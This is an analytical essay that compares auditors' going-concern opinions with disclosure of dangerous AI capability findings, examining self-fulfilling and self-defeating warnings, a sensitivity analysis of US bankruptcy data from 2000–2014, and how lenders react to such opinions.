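# Whether disclosing a dangerous capability finding changes the outcome it warns about

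## How a warning can change what it warns about

A public warning about a danger can make that danger more or less likely, because people read the warning and act on it. Auditors have faced this problem for decades. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI), who test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, now face a version of it.

Suppose a manufacturer has lost money three years in a row and needs its bank to renew a loan in the spring. Its auditor, the outside accountant who checks its annual accounts, doubts that the company will last another year and must say so in a public report. The bank reads the report and refuses the loan. By summer the company is bankrupt. The auditor's doubt proved correct, but the report may have helped cause the bankruptcy.

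An evaluator might find that an unreleased AI model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. If the evaluator publishes the finding, the makers of the vulnerable software may rush to repair it. But rival AI companies may also rush to build a model that can do the same, and criminals learn what to look for. The AI company Anthropic faced roughly this choice in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

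### What the auditor and the evaluator report

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a company can keep operating over the coming year. For public companies in the United States, the rules are in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2415*, which limits the period considered to one year beyond the date of the accounts. The auditor starts with the findings of the ordinary audit, such as recurring losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer. If these raise substantial doubt, the auditor looks at management's plans to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or raise new capital, and judges whether management can carry them out. If substantial doubt remains, the audit report must include a paragraph containing the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern".

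When managers themselves conclude that there is substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business, they must disclose it in the interim and annual accounts, according to *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities*, a guide from the Center for Audit Quality. Outside the United States, many auditors follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its revised standard (IAASB, 2025) requires auditors to look at least twelve months ahead from the day the company approves its accounts, and applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

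Officially, a going-concern opinion is not a forecast. Under the American standard, an auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and readers should not take the absence of a going-concern paragraph as assurance that the company will survive. The international board, the IAASB, also wanted auditors' statements to include a reminder that they don't guarantee a company's survival, according to its *Basis for Conclusions*. Lenders and investors may well treat the opinion as a forecast anyway.

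The procedure is circular because whether a plan to borrow will work depends on lenders, who will read the audit report. The American standard forbids an auditor from writing that the company will survive if its bank keeps supporting it. Its examples of unacceptable wording include a sentence beginning "Unless the Company is able to obtain financial support", even though for some companies that is probably the most exact description of the situation.

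A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can seriously help people cause grave harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists other abilities worth testing, including chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and the capacity to act autonomously. Evaluators may give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks (a benchmark), try by hand to elicit harmful behaviour (red-teaming), or compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help (an uplift study).

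The evaluator may be the developer's own staff, an outside organisation such as METR, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Outsiders tend to see less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who can often query a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it, and who have days rather than weeks to test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

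An evaluator's result usually matters because it bears on a threshold in the developer's safety policy, and that threshold can be as loose as "substantial doubt". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one policy whose cyber threshold is the automation of powerful attacks that could cause "critical damage". The policy names benchmarks for testing this but no score that would trigger action, and it earned 10 percent on the review's criterion for quantitative thresholds. So the evaluator, like the auditor, has to make a judgement, and two honest people could reach different ones.

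### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating warnings

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used an invented bank to explain how a prediction can cause what it predicts. In his example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not change its orbit.

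Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the start. That fits a rumour about a healthy bank, but it fits auditing badly, because a company that receives a going-concern opinion is normally in difficulty already. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a better test by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, such as whether the bank would have survived if depositors had trusted it. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. An auditor's warning can do damage without that mistake, because a banker may know that refusing credit will make the company fail.

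A warning is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, whether or not the fear behind it was sound, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely because people act on the warning. Merton called the second kind the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote, although it is what most people who issue warnings hope to achieve.

The same warning can both help cause the outcome it describes and help prevent it. The Sharman Inquiry's *Going Concern and Liquidity Risks* (2011), a British report that followed the credit crisis, drew on evidence that directors kept quiet about their companies' difficulties partly because they feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bank teams that rescue troubled borrowers told the inquiry that too much disclosure could drive supporters away, but that a turnaround was more likely when managers recognised the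 trouble early and engaged with it.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate forecasting is in general impossible when the forecast itself affects the result, because a public economic forecast can negate itself. In 1954 Modigliani and others proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct, according to the history in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). The subject is now called performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys it.

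More than one forecast may be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an auditor publishes the probability that a company will fail. If the auditor publishes 5 percent, lenders stay calm and 5 in 100 such companies fail. A published figure of 60 percent would instead drive lenders away, and 60 in 100 would fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the second causes many more failures, so a good track record cannot show that a warning did no harm. Conversely, a self-defeating warning can do good and still look wrong, as when software makers repair every flaw an evaluator warned of, no attack follows, and the evaluator looks like an alarmist.

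### Predicting an event and causing it

Companies whose auditors issue going-concern opinions go bankrupt more often than others. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, separate two explanations. One is that the auditor has private information, which is knowledge of the risk that outside researchers cannot see, such as confidential documents or a feel for how the firm is run. This information leads the auditor to issue the opinion, but the company would have gone bankrupt even without the opinion. The other is the inducement effect, the part of the link between warning and outcome that the warning itself causes, for instance when it leads a lender to pull a line of credit.

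An invented example shows how to separate a warning's effect from the risk that was already there. Suppose auditors warn that 1,000 companies may fail, and 120 of them, or 12 percent, go bankrupt within the year. Among companies that look the same on paper but received no warning, 2 percent go bankrupt. A naive comparison would attribute the whole sixfold difference to the warning. Suppose also that 80 of the same 1,000 companies, or 8 percent, would have gone bankrupt that year without the warnings.

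The causal risk ratio is the probability of the event if the warning is issued, divided by its probability if it is not:

causal risk ratio = 12% ÷ 8% = 1.5

The risk difference is the first of those probabilities minus the second, in percentage points:

risk difference = 12% − 8% = 4 points

Of the ten-point gap in failure rates between companies with and without opinions, six points reflect what the auditors knew. The opinions themselves caused the other four points, which represent forty companies that would otherwise have survived the year.

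The ratio and the difference in risk are both useful measures. A warning that raises a company's risk from 0.1 to 0.3 percent triples it but adds only 0.2 percentage points. A warning that raises it from 40 to 50 percent has a ratio of only 1.25 but does far more damage, because it adds 10 points. A self-defeating warning lowers the risk, so the ratio is below one and the difference is negative.

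Each company either receives the opinion or does not, so no one can observe the 8 percent in the example. Researchers have tried to bound it for American companies, using data from 2000 to 2014. They had thousands of comparable cases, which AI lacks, but the same confusion could arise. If attackers use a model for break-ins a few months after an evaluator warned that it was good at them, the warning may have tipped them off, or they may have used the model anyway because it was good at break-ins.

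### What a disclosed AI finding can set in motion

One way a warning can change the outcome is by prompting competitors to speed up. A published finding that a model can do something remarkable and dangerous shows them that the capability is possible and roughly how far behind they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines racing as the rapid development of powerful AI by states and companies for perceived geopolitical, security or commercial reasons. Racing leaves them less able to be careful or to notice signs of danger.

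A warning can also make harm more likely through the technical detail it discloses. Most obviously, a misuser can learn which model to ask and how. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also warns of "attention hazards", where even a report without instructions can give people the idea of misuse. A quantitative test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress, a risk that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises about sharing evaluation methods between countries.

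A developer can also lose money or access by disclosing a finding. Customers may leave, a government may restrict who can use the model, and lawyers may demand the documents behind the finding. Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access lists reputational damage from concerning behaviour among the risks a developer takes when it gives external evaluators access.

A warning can also help protect people from the danger it describes, which is the reason for giving one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that people who discover a dangerous ability report it to a coordinator, or directly to defenders in government and industry, so that defenders can prepare before attackers catch up. Governments may also respond with rules. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that a concrete test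 result can build support for safety requirements or for restrictions on further development.

When a going-concern opinion backfires, it helps cause the bankruptcy the auditor warned of. A frightening evaluation that drives away an AI developer's customers is not self-fulfilling in this way, because the evaluator warned of cyberattacks, not lost sales. Races and leaks, however, can bring the predicted danger closer, through the tested model or through another developer's.

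Calculating a causal risk ratio for an AI disclosure therefore requires defining the event first. If the event is a major AI-assisted attack, commercial loss counts only if it changes the probability of one. It might lower that probability, because a developer short of money may build more slowly, or raise it, because customers may move to a less careful competitor. Commercial loss clearly matters in the decision to disclose, since a developer that expects to lose business has a reason to withhold a finding even when publishing it would make everyone else safer.

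### Audiences, and ways of saying less

How a warning can change the outcome depends on who receives it. A finding can go to the public, to a government, to the developer whose model it concerns, or to rival developers. Publication reaches all of them, including people who might misuse the finding. A private report to the developer may get a flaw fixed but leave everyone else unaware of similar flaws in other models.

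The Frontier Model Forum recommends that high-level findings from biological tests generally be public, that detailed methods stay within trusted networks, and that exploitable weaknesses go only to those who need them in order to act. Its trusted networks include other AI developers, so a finding kept from the public can still reach the companies most able to race. Telling governments also carries risks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a study of cooperation between government AI institutes, cautions that an institute could harm its relationship with the developers it tests if it passes on detailed results unilaterally. The IAASB similarly encourages auditors to consider taking serious going-concern problems to an appropriate authority before the audit report comes out, though it leaves any firm duty to national law.

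An evaluator can limit who sees the details of a finding without understating it, which would mean reporting less danger than the evidence shows. For example, the evaluator can publish an accurate overall risk level and withhold the details someone would need to cause harm. But leaving out the worst result, so that readers come away reassured, is understating by omission.

Delay is harder to judge. The industry guidance allows evaluators to withhold a specific vulnerability until the developer has fixed it, or for a preset time such as twelve months. That may be sensible, but a defender who needed the information in the first month is little better off than if the evaluator had never disclosed it. Evaluators can also soften a warning's wording, which the American auditing standard tries to prevent by banning "if" and "unless". A lower risk rating is easy to defend when the threshold has no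 number, because the evaluator can describe the same results as falling just short of it.

The least visible form is a narrow test. An evaluation can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better attempt might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model initially exploited 5 percent of the flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Another project gave it better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who stopped at the first result could have published a complete and accurate report of it and still left readers badly misinformed about the model's ability. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the evaluator had run out of time or had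 preferred not to look further.

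## Auditors' going-concern opinions and bankruptcy in the United States, 2000–2014

Between 2000 and 2014, listed American companies with a going-concern opinion went bankrupt about fifteen times as often as those without one. Papakostas and colleagues tried to estimate how much of that gap the opinions caused. They concluded that the opinions pushed some companies into bankruptcy. The number depends on how much auditors knew that the public didn't, which outsiders can't measure.

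### The raw rates

Papakostas and colleagues (*Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2023) collected 20,773 firm-years, each covering one company for one year. Auditors issued going-concern opinions in 1,535 of them. In 522 firm-years, the company filed for bankruptcy within a year of the audit report. Of those filings, 282 followed a going-concern opinion, and the other 240 were among the 19,238 firm-years without one.

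bankruptcy rate with an opinion = 282 ÷ 1,535 = 18.4%

bankruptcy rate without an opinion = 240 ÷ 19,238 = 1.25%

ratio of the two rates = 14.7

The 18.4 percent figure is in line with other American data. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) covers 2,921 companies that received their first going-concern opinion between 1999 and 2015, and 16.8 percent of them entered bankruptcy within a year.

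More than four in five companies that received a going-concern opinion did not file for bankruptcy within the year. Almost half of the 522 bankruptcies came without such an opinion, including that of the electronics retailer RadioShack, whose auditor, PwC, issued none in 2014.

The ratio of 15 does not show that opinions cause bankruptcies, because it also reflects the trouble that led auditors to issue them.

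Researchers can see some of a company's financial trouble in its debts, cash, profits, credit rating and share price, and can compare companies that look alike on all of them. Papakostas and colleagues used about twenty such characteristics, including how long the company had employed its auditor and how heavily investors were betting against its shares. But they could not control for private information, such as a letter in which the bank refuses to renew the company's loan. Such a letter is a confounder, because it makes both a going-concern opinion and a bankruptcy more likely.

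### Why the usual methods fail

Randomly choosing which struggling companies receive a going-concern opinion would let researchers measure the opinion's effect by comparing failure rates, but no regulator would allow it.

Without an experiment, researchers often look for an instrument, which is something that changes the chance of a warning but has no other connection with the outcome. Strict auditors are more likely than lenient ones to issue a going-concern opinion on an identical company, but companies choose their auditors, as Papakostas and colleagues point out. If weak companies seek out lenient auditors, the clients of strict and lenient firms will differ in their risk of bankruptcy before anyone writes an opinion, and strictness will not be a valid instrument.

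Comparing companies before and after the warning doesn't work well either. In a student thesis, *Determinants and Consequences of Going Concern Opinions*, Stevens used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change after an event. The design relies on the two groups having moved in parallel until then. Stevens found that companies began to deteriorate several years before their first warning and continued to decline afterwards. The later decline would be expected even if no one had reacted to the opinion.

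### Putting a number on what the auditor knows

Papakostas and colleagues therefore gave up on finding a single answer and did a sensitivity analysis. They assumed a certain amount of private information, calculated the effect of opinions under that assumption, and repeated the calculation with different amounts.

For each company, the researchers first estimated the probability of three observable combinations from its public characteristics: an opinion followed by bankruptcy, bankruptcy without an opinion, and an opinion without bankruptcy. They used a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of a hundred small decision trees.

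Next they represented everything else the auditor knows by a single number, *u*. A positive *u* is bad news that outsiders can't see, a negative *u* is good news, and zero means that the auditor knows nothing relevant beyond the public figures. The number enters all three equations of the model:

chance of an opinion = Φ(*g* + *u*)

chance of bankruptcy after an opinion = Φ(*b*₁ + *u*)

chance of bankruptcy without an opinion = Φ(*b*₀ + *u*)

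Here *g*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ are scores that depend on the company's public characteristics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of −2.33, for example, corresponds to a 1 percent risk of bankruptcy. If *u* is 1, the score rises to −1.33 and the risk to about 9 percent. If *u* is −1, the risk drops to about 0.04 percent.

Because *u* appears in every line, bad news raises the chance of both a going-concern opinion and a bankruptcy. The model can therefore produce a strong link between the two even when opinions have no effect. An opinion has an effect only if *b*₁ is larger than *b*₀.

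The researchers then had to assume a standard deviation, σ, for how much *u* varies from company to company. Auditors know almost nothing that the public doesn't when σ is near zero, but when σ is 1, it is quite ordinary for an auditor to know something that would raise a company's risk from 1 percent to 9 percent. After the researchers fixed the distribution of *u*, a computer could search for the values of *g*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ that reproduced the three estimated probabilities.

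Last, they calculated each company's risk of bankruptcy with and without an opinion, averaging over all possible values of *u*. This removes the confounding. It corresponds to an imaginary intervention in which someone issues the opinion regardless of what the auditor knows, so companies with bad hidden news are no more likely than others to receive it.

The weak point is the choice of σ. The model has three unknown scores and three probabilities to match, so it can fit the same data with either well-informed or ignorant auditors. More data of the same kind would not help, so someone has to judge from outside the model how much auditors know.

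### How the estimate falls as auditors know more

Papakostas and colleagues ran the calculation for seven distributions of private information. In the table, the ratio is the average of individual companies' causal risk ratios, and the risk difference is in percentage points. Brackets contain 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value if the model and the assumed distribution are right.

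| Assumed private information | Average ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (normal, σ = 0.1) | 111 (39.6 to 279) | 10.0 (7.1 to 12.9) |
| Moderate (normal, σ = 0.5) | 33.9 (11.8 to 91.7) | 4.1 (2.7 to 5.6) |
| Large (normal, σ = 1) | 4.08 (1.82 to 9.79) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Mostly good news (σ = 0.88) | 27.8 (9.69 to 74.9) | 2.8 (1.8 to 4.0) |
| Mostly bad news (σ = 1.05) | 1.51 (1.14 to 2.46) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4) |
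| Usually none, occasionally decisive either way (σ = 0.64) | 24.4 (8.40 to 64.2) | 2.3 (1.9 to 2.9) |
| Usually none, occasionally decisive and mostly bad (σ = 0.49) | 25.6 (8.09 to 72.0) | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.1) |

An opinion adds ten percentage points to the average company's risk of bankruptcy if auditors know almost nothing extra, and less than one if they know a great deal. The estimates differ between rows by much more than the width of most of their intervals, so the main uncertainty is how much extra auditors know, and a bigger sample would do little to reduce it.

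The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. The "mostly good news" and "mostly bad news" rows have similar standard deviations, yet the risk difference in the first is nine times that in the second. Hidden bad news explains both the opinion and the bankruptcy, so less of the bankruptcy risk can be attributed to the opinion. Auditors' private information probably leans towards bad news, because managers are more willing to announce a new contract than a lost one, and this is a reason to take the lowest row seriously.

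The last two rows may be closer to how auditing works, though. They are based on the assumption that an auditor knows almost nothing special about at least nine in ten companies, and something decisive about the rest. In the bad cases *u* is around 2, which raises a 1 percent risk to about 37 percent. An auditor who has read the bank's letter would be in roughly that position. On these assumptions, opinions add a little over two points.

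An older statistical model offers a hint about σ. The bivariate probit assumes that the hidden factors follow a normal distribution and that every public characteristic has a linear effect. Those assumptions are strict enough for the model to estimate private information and the effect of opinions at the same time. Papakostas and colleagues distrust it, with good reason, because the answer comes from the assumed shape of the curves. Still, when they fitted it to their data, it put the correlation between the hidden causes of opinions and of bankruptcies at 0.42. They treat this as equivalent to a σ of about 0.49. But the conversion they give elsewhere in the paper, which also follows from their equations, is different:

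σ = √(0.42 ÷ (1 − 0.42)) = 0.85

A σ of 0.85 would put the effect between the rows for moderate and large private information, or between 4.1 and 0.7 points. This is weak evidence that auditors know more than the "moderate" row assumes.

The researchers also tested their method on invented data with known answers. When they assumed the right distribution of private information, the method did fairly well, estimating an average ratio of 3.27 in one test where the true figure was 3.10. When they assumed a variance (the square of σ) of 0.6 instead of the true 3, the estimate for the same data rose to 11.3. In another test, assuming a variance eight times too large produced an estimate of 1.40 when the true ratio was 8.63. Underestimating what auditors know therefore means blaming their opinions for too many bankruptcies, possibly by a wide margin.

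There is a way to ask the question without choosing a distribution at all. The E-value measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the warning and the outcome to explain the whole association. For an observed ratio *R*, the formula is:

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

The raw ratio of 14.7 gives an E-value of about 29. A factor that fully explained the ratio would have to be about 29 times as common among companies with going-concern opinions as among the others, and would have to multiply the risk of bankruptcy by about 29. A factor that strong would be implausible in most fields, but being on the verge of default is one, and checking for it is part of the auditor's job.

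### Why the average ratios are so large

The average ratio of 111 is much higher than the raw ratio of 15 because it averages the ratios of individual companies, most of which were in no danger of bankruptcy.

In a hypothetical example with two companies, an auditor's opinion would raise the first company's risk of bankruptcy from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, a ratio of 100, and the second's from 10 percent to 12 percent, a ratio of 1.2. The average of the two ratios is about 51, but the average risk across both companies rises only from about 5 percent to 6.5 percent, a ratio of 1.3. The first company accounts for nearly all of the average ratio, even though the opinion raises the second company's risk by more percentage points.

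In 2001, Apple's auditor, KPMG, issued no going-concern opinion and had no reason to. With σ set to 0.5, Papakostas and colleagues put Apple's risk of bankruptcy at about 0.1 percent without an opinion and 2.4 percent with one. The average estimate of its causal risk ratio was 247, with an interval from 11.2 to 1,392. This average is much higher than 24, the ratio of the two reported risks, because the method averages the ratio over many plausible values of each risk. When the risk without an opinion is just above zero, the ratio rises into the thousands and pulls up the average.

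The video-rental chain Blockbuster did receive a going-concern opinion, in 2009. Under the model, its risk of bankruptcy was 2.9 percent without the opinion and 10.7 percent with it. The average ratio of the two risks was 4.21, about a sixtieth of Apple's. But the risk difference was larger, at 7.8 points against 2.3 for Apple, which makes Blockbuster the more worrying case if the concern is that auditors' opinions cause companies to fail.

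The average ratio is also unstable, which makes it a poor headline figure. Papakostas and colleagues report an average observed ratio of about 53, before any allowance for private information. Assuming almost no private information should give nearly the same number, but their table gives 111, about twice as much. The two averages presumably treat the uncertainty in each company's risk differently.

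Dividing the average risk with an opinion by the average risk without one avoids most of this. The paper's appendix contains the figures for doing so:

| Assumed private information | Average risk without an opinion | Average risk with an opinion | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (σ = 0.1) | 1.5% | 11.5% | 7.5 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.5) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 3.2 |
| Large (σ = 1) | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3 |
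| Mostly bad news (σ = 1.05) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |

The ratio of 4.08 for large private information falls to 1.3, and the lowest ratio, 1.51, falls to 1.1. An opinion that raises the risk of bankruptcy by about 30% is still serious for a struggling company, but that effect is far smaller than a quadrupling of the risk.

The risk difference is the safer guide because it doesn't involve dividing by a number close to zero. It also translates directly into companies. A difference of 0.7 percentage points means seven extra bankruptcies for every thousand opinions, provided the companies receiving them are a cross-section of the whole sample. The averages cover all 20,773 firm-years, most of them for companies that no auditor doubted. Multiplying 0.7% by the 1,535 opinions that auditors actually issued would not give the number of bankruptcies those opinions caused, because the companies that received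 them were much more fragile than average.

The effect seems to be larger among fragile companies. With σ at 0.5, an opinion raised the estimated risk of bankruptcy by an average of 12 percentage points, from 7.3 percent to 19.3, in the 2,073 firm-years with the highest liabilities relative to assets. Among the rest, the effect was larger for companies with a credit rating from Standard & Poor's. Papakostas and colleagues find this reassuring because an opinion ought to hurt these companies most. Some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate after an opinion, and rating agencies tend to downgrade the company.

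That argument only partly supports the inducement effect. The model assumes that auditors' private information has the same distribution at every company. Auditors of heavily indebted companies may well learn more privately, for instance from correspondence with lenders. If so, the model underestimates what they know about these companies and counts part of their foresight as an effect of their opinions. The researchers also assume that private information at one company is unrelated to that at another. They admit that this is doubtful, because a shock can hit a whole industry, but they expect it to affect the width of the intervals more than the estimates.

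### A model that cannot find a helpful warning

Papakostas and colleagues assumed in their model that a going-concern opinion never makes bankruptcy less likely, which they call an "uncontroversial belief". If the assumption is true, it makes the estimates more precise. In simulations where it was true, imposing it brought the model's estimates closer to the true values.

In principle, a company can respond to a going-concern opinion in four ways. It may survive with or without the opinion, go bankrupt with or without it, go bankrupt only because of it, or survive only because of it. An opinion might save a company if, for example, the shock forces managers to sell a loss-making division while someone will still buy it. If an opinion never saves a company, the risk difference is the share of companies that the opinion bankrupts.

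If going-concern opinions save some companies, the risk difference is the share of companies that the opinions bankrupt minus the share that they save. Suppose auditors issue opinions to 1,000 companies, and the opinions bankrupt 30 and save 20. The difference is one percentage point, although the opinions changed the outcome for 50 companies. If the opinions instead bankrupted 20 and saved 30, the difference would be minus one point and the warnings would be self-defeating on balance, but this model cannot produce a negative difference.

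The belief is more open to dispute than it sounds. British banks' rescue teams told the Sharman Inquiry that troubled companies are more likely to recover when their managers face the trouble early, and an auditor's opinion can make them face it. The bivariate probit, which lacks the restriction, produced some negative estimates for the same American companies. Papakostas and colleagues consider those estimates unreasonable and count their absence as an advantage of the new method. The probit is a crude model, and the negative estimates may well be an artefact of it. But a real self-defeating effect would also have produced negative estimates, so rejecting them for being negative assumes that no such effect exists.

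The same assumption weakens the evidence that opinions have any effect. Under the model, no company's ratio can fall below 1. Random error can therefore push a ratio up but not below 1, and the average of thousands of such ratios will be above 1 almost regardless of the true effect. The interval for large private information, 1.82 to 9.79, lies entirely above 1, but this is weaker evidence against "no effect" than it would normally be. The limit is sometimes visible in individual results, such as the interval of 1.00 to 5.14 for Six Flags, a theme-park company that received an opinion in 2009 and went bankrupt.

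Papakostas and colleagues conclude that private information would have to be extreme to rule out induced bankruptcies entirely. This seems fair for the rows with moderate private information, where the model's floor is unlikely to explain an effect of two to four points. It is less convincing for the lowest row, where the effect is only 0.3 points under an assumption about auditors that isn't far-fetched. Without the floor, the estimate for that row might have been zero or even a small benefit.

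### Evidence from other studies

*Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, an earlier working paper by Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016), examined whether auditors' opinions predict bankruptcy or help cause it. Three of its four authors later wrote the 2023 paper with Papakostas and Murray. Accounting researchers have cited the working paper as evidence that opinions hasten bankruptcy. That reading is too strong, because the later estimates vary widely with the assumption about private information.

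Most other studies match companies that received a going-concern opinion with equally distressed companies that did not. Gleason, Nagle and colleagues (2022), in *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, did this for American companies and found that the opinion predicted bankruptcy in the following year. The link was stronger around 2002, when accounting scandals led Congress to tighten the rules for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not during the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

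Gleason and colleagues interpret the link between going-concern opinions and bankruptcy as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But they matched companies on measurable distress, so the result still reflects auditors' private information. The comparison between periods is also hard to interpret, because auditors, like lenders, may change their behavior in a crisis. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of financially stressed American companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010, found that auditors became more likely to issue a going-concern opinion before a bankruptcy once the crisis had begun. If auditors warn about a different mix of companies, the link between opinions and bankruptcy can change even if each opinion does as much harm as before.

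Studies in Germany and Belgium found a similar pattern. Frey (2014), in a thesis on listed German companies, paired those that received a going-concern opinion with similar companies that did not, and found that an opinion raised the probability that the business would end. There was no such effect during the global financial crisis, possibly because lenders were refusing credit to weak companies anyway. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* (2003) found that opinions significantly raised the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium. These results make it less likely that the association is peculiar to the United States, but they do little to show that it is causal, because Belgian and German auditors also have private information.

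*The auditor's going-concern disclosure as a self-fulfilling prophecy* (1999) followed companies after 231 first-time disclosures, estimating the risk of bankruptcy separately for each period. The risk was highest in the first year and then fell significantly. The study presents this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the shock of the opinion does its damage quickly. But American auditors must say whether a company is likely to survive for about a year. If their judgments are reasonably accurate, the companies they doubt will tend to fail within a year, whether or not anyone reads the opinion. The weakest companies also fail first, which leaves a healthier group for the second year.

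The clearest evidence against a self-fulfilling effect comes from Britain. In *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, Citron and Taffler (2001) studied distressed companies with audit reports from 1986 to 1993. Companies whose auditors disclosed going-concern doubts were no more likely to fail than those whose auditors did not. Three out of four disclosures were not followed by failure before the next accounts. The severity of a company's distress explained both the disclosure and the failure.

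Even if going-concern opinions are harmless, companies that receive them should fail more often than similar companies, because auditors have private information. Citron and Taffler found no such excess. British auditors of the time may have known little that wasn't in the accounts, in which case the result shows no sign of harm. Their opinions may instead have saved enough companies to offset the expected excess. Or the sample may have been too small or too mixed to reveal a modest difference. An effect of under one percentage point, like those in the lower rows of the American table, would be very hard to detect in any study of a few hundred companies.

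Recent work has focused more on how well opinions predict failure than on what they cause. *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues, 2020) measured how much opinions add to the predictive power of a statistical model of default. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) used a similar approach for American companies from 1992 to 2018, accounting for stock analysts' forecasts. Opinions were associated with a 20 to 56 percent higher probability of bankruptcy, and adding them improved the model's explanatory power by 12 to 18 percent.

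Those numbers are useful to an investor who wants to know which companies will fail, but they can't be used to separate auditors' private information from the inducement effect. Separating the two would require a change that made auditors issue more opinions without altering the companies themselves. A regulator might provide one by suddenly starting to punish auditors for missed failures in a year when little else changed. Researchers could then see whether bankruptcies rose along with the opinions, without having to guess what the auditors knew.

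## How lenders, investors and managers react to a going-concern opinion

A going-concern opinion can bankrupt a company only if somebody reacts to it. A bank might refuse a loan, shareholders might sell, or managers might cut investment that the company needs for its recovery. The evidence of such reactions is strongest for lenders, partly because many loan agreements specify what happens when an auditor expresses doubt.

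### Costlier and smaller loans

In *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting*, Chen, He and colleagues (2016) compared loans that American companies got from banks and other private lenders in the year after a clean audit report with loans from the year after a modified one, in which the auditor added a warning or explanation. After a modified report, lenders charged an average of 17 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more over the benchmark rate. A note about a change of accounting method had no effect on the rate, but a going-concern opinion added 107 basis points, or $535,000 a year in interest on a $50 million loan.

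Lenders also lent less after modified reports and more often demanded collateral. The largest cuts in loan size followed going-concern opinions, according to a summary from the researchers' university, HKUST (2018). Lenders changed the covenants too, which are the promises a borrower makes in the loan agreement. They used 3.8 percent fewer financial covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to profits, and 4.2 percent more general ones, such as a ban on paying dividends. This makes sense if the auditor's doubts make the accounts seem less reliable, because financial covenants rely on figures from those accounts.

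An extra percentage point of interest hurts a struggling company but rarely causes it to fail. However, because the study measured interest rates, it could only include loans that lenders agreed to make. It therefore leaves out the most damaging reaction, which is refusing to lend at all.

The higher rates may also reflect risks that lenders would have discovered without the auditor, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the opinions caused the higher rates. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the audit report contains. *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions* (Enomoto and Asano, 2025) cites one that Höfmann, Pott and Quick ran with bank directors. The directors relied less on the company's accounts and made less favourable lending decisions when the audit report had a going-concern section. This is better evidence that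 the opinion itself affects lending, although no real money was at stake.

### How an opinion can use up a company's cash

Handler, Lee and Rubino (2023) write in *A Lender's Guide To Going-Concern Qualifications* that loan agreements usually require the borrower to deliver audited accounts without a going-concern warning. Their sample clause gives the borrower 90 days from the end of the financial year to deliver them. If the auditor's report contains the warning, the borrower may be in default even if it has never missed a payment.

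Suppose a company owes a bank $40 million, due in four years. It has $2 million in cash and pays its suppliers from a $10 million credit line with the same bank. Its auditor issues a going-concern opinion, which breaches the loan agreement. The bank can then typically demand the $40 million at once and refuse further borrowing on the credit line. If it does, the company can no longer pay its bills, even though it could before the opinion came out.

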